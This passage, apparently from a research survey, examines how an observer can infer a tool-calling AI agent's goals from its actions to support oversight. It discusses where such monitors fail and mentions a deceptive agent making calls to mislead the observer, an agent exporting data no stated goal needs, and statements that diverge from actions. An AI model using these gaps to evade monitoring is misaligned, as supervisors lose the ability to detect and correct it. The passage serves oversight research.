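| Export data | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Send file | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

Opening the settings is a step towards closing the account, so the probability of that goal rises to 0.58. The last two calls don't bring any listed goal closer, so the probabilities stay the same. After the file is sent, the observer still assigns all its probability to the three listed goals, none of which the agent ever had.

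One repair is to add the "something else" hypothesis from the office-robot study, under which every action is equally likely, but it helps little here. If the agent can call any of nine tools at each step and "something else" starts at a probability of 0.10, it falls to 0.05 after all four calls. With β = 1, the observer model gives any particular useless call a probability of 0.09 if the agent is closing an account, which is close to the 0.11 for an agent that picks tools at random. Raising β to 3 leaves "something else" at only 0.07. It would become likely only after a long run of calls that fit none of the other goals, and this export contains two such calls.

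People seem to cope by thinking of new goals as they watch. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang et al., 2024) models this in a blocks world where the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks can spell. After each move, the model completes the stacked letters into a few likely words. It then scores how well each word explains the actor's moves and drops words that make the moves look irrational. For example, when the stacked blocks spell INK, the model may propose PINK, but it drops that word if the actor stacks a T on the P.

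On 16 problems, the model's predictions overlapped with the guesses of 100 people by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.31 for an exact calculation over every possible word and 0.30 to 0.32 for word completion alone. These differences are small, but the exact calculation covered between 145 and 807 words, while the model matched people best when it tracked only two.

An observer of a tool-calling agent could use a language model to propose candidate goals. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* uses a language model to generate the hypotheses that inverse planning then evaluates. The models Gusmão and colleagues tested only had to judge a given list of goals. An observer that proposes its own goals could add "data export" when it sees the export call, but by then the agent has only one call left to make.

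A list of alternative goals also fails when the agent pursues several goals in turn. If a customer asks for a refund and then closes the account, the observer gives each goal a probability of 0.42, as if only one could be true. Dividing the log into separate tasks first would avoid this. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to do this on phone logs, and two of the four placed every boundary correctly. However, the participants had recorded their intentions when they switched apps, so a visible event marked most boundaries. An agent that uses the same tools for every request may produce no such event.

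An observer that correctly infers the agent's goal may still be wrong about the user's. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes "wrong-goal execution", in which an agent follows a valid path of tool calls to a goal the user did not intend. The calls look efficient, so the observer cannot detect the mistake from its posterior over goals. The proposed fix is to have the agent ask a clarifying question before it acts on an ambiguous request.

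### Exploration and retries

The observer treats a detour as evidence because it assumes the agent is roughly efficient. But a language-model agent may take different routes to the same goal for no particular reason. *AgentLTL* (2026) shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs had identical prompts and gave the same final answer, but made different tool calls.

Some agents also make many calls that they don't need. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that search the web and write reports, visiting roughly 70 to 140 domains per request. A language model rated the reports almost as useful when the agents drew on a tenth of the domains (8.54) as when they drew on all of them (8.55). An observer that expects efficient plans would have to treat most of those visits as waste.

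*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a rational-choice model fits a language model's behaviour. The language model, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers used its internal activations to estimate how much it valued each position, assuming that it chose moves by the same kind of exponential formula as the observer models use. The fitted formula predicted 45.2% of its moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the error may come from this way of estimating the values. But the same method recovered an optimal planner's moves much better, so the language model's own behaviour seems to be at least partly responsible.

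Exploratory calls can mislead the customer-service observer more than retries can. If the agent tries to open an order, gets an error and tries again, the current-state rule gives the same probabilities as before because the remaining costs haven't changed. But an agent with a refund to issue might check the stock just to gather information, and the observer would then assign a probability of 0.58 to a replacement. A deceptive agent would make the same call to mislead the observer on purpose.

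The observer can correct for this by learning how often the agent makes each call. Suppose past logs show that it starts with a stock check in 40% of replacements, but also in 30% of refunds and 30% of closures. After a stock check, the probability of a replacement is then:

```
0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 0.40
```

A deliberate signal loses strength in the same way. If the agent then starts checking stock first in every replacement, the probability should rise to 0.63, but the observer will keep using 0.40 until it has logs of the new behaviour.

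Another approach drops the assumption that the agent is planning. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model writes short programs that could have produced the observed behaviour, and Bayes' rule weights each program by how well it predicts the actions. This would suit an agent that always checks stock because its instructions require it. But such a program may predict the next call without identifying the request that prompted it.

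### Imperfect tool descriptions

Domains compiled from tool schemas can omit preconditions and effects. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) addresses this by letting an action have *possible* preconditions and effects as well as known ones. In the customer-service domain, the stock check could be modeled as a possible precondition of shipping.

Each possible entry may or may not be real, so ten of them allow 1,024 complete domains. Pereira avoids running a planner on all of them by extending the landmark method with new kinds of landmark that account for the uncertain entries. In tests on domains with some information removed, the extended method was fast and, compared with the original, accurate at most levels of incompleteness.

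A cost-based observer could average over the possible domains instead. If the stock check is a real precondition, making it first gives a replacement a weight of 2.72. If it isn't, the weight is 1. An observer that considers both versions equally likely would use the average, 1.86:

```
P(replace) = 1.86 / (1.86 + 1 + 1) = 0.48
```

This value lies between the 0.58 of an observer that knows the rule and the 0.33 of one that is unaware of it. So an agent planning a legible order should expect a weaker signal when the observer is unsure of the rules.

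Neither method helps if a tool or a relevant fact is missing from the domain. Pereira's test domains also started out complete, so the errors in them may not resemble those that arise when a program matches tool inputs and outputs by name. Giving each kind of request its own tool, a form of goal recognition design, would leave fewer of these matches to guess.

### Cheap to run, costly to undo

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, notes that a tool call may send messages, change outside systems or trigger irreversible actions. Such a call can take a fraction of a second and cost almost nothing. The planning models assign each action a single cost, so a designer has to decide what it measures.

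The choice changes what the observer concludes from the same four calls. The table extends the earlier comparison of shipping costs to a call measured by its computing time.

| Meaning of the cost | Cost of shipping | P(replace) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| One unit per call | 1 | 0.84 |
| Difficulty of undoing a mistake | 3 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is justified only if the agent avoids calls that are hard to undo. If the agent treats shipping as just another call, the observer will be too confident that shipping the parcel was intentional. The cost in the recognition rule should therefore describe the agent's reluctance to make a call, not the harm the call could do. The harm matters when someone decides whether to check on the agent. A 10% chance that it is about to close the wrong account may justify a question, while the same chance of an unnecessary lookup probably doesn't.

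Estimating the agent's reluctance is difficult. A designer could fit the costs to past behaviour, as Okcu and colleagues fitted values to positions on a grid. But their result with four moves was modest, which suggests that the estimates for a large set of tools could be poor.

### What "refund the order" leaves open

A planning goal leaves out motives and side effects. An agent with the goal "refund the order" might be compensating a customer for a faulty product or trying to end an unpleasant conversation. It may or may not mind cancelling other items in the process. The observer can't distinguish these cases if the calls are the same.

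The same problem arises in studies of computer users. Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models, Big Results*, point out that someone may choose a flight for its price or its departure time, and the clicks look identical. In another example, a user wants to delete all emails from a certain sender but there are none, so the record contains no deletion and no sign that the user wanted one. *IntPro* (2026), which infers intent from an action and its context, also acknowledges that context may narrow the possible intents without identifying a single one.

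A designer could split the goal into "refund the order and change nothing else" and "refund the order by any means". These goals lead to different plans only when a shortcut exists. For example, cancelling an entire order might refund every item in one call, while refunding a single item takes three. An agent that takes the longer route then gives some evidence that it is trying to leave the rest of the order unchanged.

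Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove a more general limit in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that the agent chooses the best action according to its own causal model, and that this model correctly predicts what each action does in the setting where the observer has watched the agent. The observer even sees how well each outcome serves the agent's objective. In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. A new group of patients also takes a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models fit everything the observer has seen, but the first treatment is better for the new patients under one model and the second is better under the other.

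They also show that behaviour alone can't reveal how harmful the agent believes its decisions to be. Observations can sometimes rule out particular choices in a new setting, but a correctly inferred refund goal is a weak basis for predicting what the agent will do when the refund system changes or a new shortcut appears.

### Inferring intent from recorded traces

Recent studies infer intent from real interface records, mostly by giving them to language models instead of comparing plan costs. Cohen and colleagues used records of people doing tasks on websites and phones. Their system summarises each screen and action, then a second model turns the summaries into a description of what the user wanted. Yan and colleagues used phone logs, mostly generated by simulated users, but all their test data came from real users.

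In *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded novices using software such as Photoshop and Excel. The participants explained aloud what they were doing, and the researchers got the correct answers from these explanations, but the models saw only the screen. Jeong and colleagues tested software agents. Their observer's prompt included five solved examples, and it tried to reconstruct the user's request from the web domains a research agent visited.

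| Study | Records | Task | Best result | Tests early inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2,350 website tasks and 15,283 phone tasks | Describe the user's intent | F1 of 0.75 for websites, 0.63 for phones | No, complete traces |
| Yan and colleagues | 72,511 intentions, 13,149 from real users | Describe each intention | Similarity of 0.50 to the user's description | No, complete segments |
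| Yang and colleagues | 67.5 hours of screen recordings | Choose the immediate aim from four options | 71.4% correct | Yes, within short segments |
| Jeong and colleagues | Domains visited for 163 requests | Reconstruct the request | 0.77 for matching the purpose | No, whole sessions or subsets |

The scores measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. F1 here compares the facts in a description with the true ones, similarity compares the meanings of two texts, and Jeong and colleagues had a language model judge how well the purposes matched. A perfect score may also be unrealistic, because Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's descriptions of the same trace matched in only 80% of website tasks and 76% of phone tasks.

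Legible planning depends on how much an observer can infer from the beginning of a trace, and only Yang and colleagues tested this. They gave models the first 25%, 50% and 75% of a segment, and accuracy improved with each increase. But each segment covers an immediate aim, such as creating a progress bar, so the test doesn't show how soon a model could identify the purpose of a whole task. Similar actions could also have different purposes. Repeated use of "undo", for example, could mean that someone was confused or was carefully refining a design.

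Yan and colleagues also had models predict a user's next intention from previous ones, and the best model chose the right category 54% of the time. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) sets a similar task, in which a model uses screenshots to suggest what a user will want before the user gives any instruction. Both tasks depend on habits and context, so they don't measure what the first few actions of a new task reveal.

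The results for research agents suggest that early inference may sometimes be possible. When the observer saw only 40% of the domains, the score for matching the purpose hardly changed, and with 10% it was still 0.61. A domain name often reveals the topic by itself, unlike a call to `get_record`. But the visible domains were not necessarily the first ones the agent visited, so the test does not measure how quickly an observer could have identified the request.

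### What the agent writes and what it does

MacNally and colleagues objected that explicit messages need a shared protocol and risk overloading a supervisor, and that training, language and culture affect whether people understand them.

These objections are weaker for a language-model agent, which can write "I'm sending a replacement for the broken lamp" in the customer's own language before its first call. The sentence states the goal and also the reason for it, which no order of lookups could convey. Too many messages can still overwhelm a supervisor, but so can a log of tool calls, and written messages are easier to search and summarise than the speech of several robots talking at once.

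The remaining argument for watching actions is that an agent's statements may not match its actions. Okcu and colleagues provide evidence for and against this, but they studied single moves on a grid, not goals or tool calls. When they replaced the model's reasoning with text from a different decision, its choice of move followed the new text, so written reasoning can influence action. But they also describe three cases in which the model chose to move in a direction even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how often such mismatches happen.

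How well a statement predicts the agent's choice also depends on when the agent makes it. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the text also contained an explicit commitment to a move, and in all but one of these the preference had settled before the commitment appeared, usually hundreds of tokens earlier. A statement at the start of a task may therefore describe a choice that the agent later changes, while one at the end is more likely to reflect a settled choice but gives the observer less warning.

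An observer can combine an agent's stated goal with its actions by using the statement to set its prior. Suppose the agent says it is issuing a refund but ships a replacement, and such statements are right 95% of the time, with the errors split evenly between the other two goals. With unit costs, the observer still assigns a refund a probability of 0.83 after all four calls. If shipping instead costs 3, the probability of a replacement rises to 0.59. If costs stay at one unit but the domain records that shipping rules out a refund, it rises to 0.95. So how far actions can correct a false statement depends on the same action costs and effects that are hard to get right.

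The observer can use the agent's stated goal more simply by checking each call against plans for that goal, which doesn't require a list of alternative goals. If the agent says it is issuing a refund and then exports the customer's data, the observer can flag the export immediately because no efficient refund plan includes it. The observer would also flag a harmless stock check, so it would still need to know how often the agent explores.
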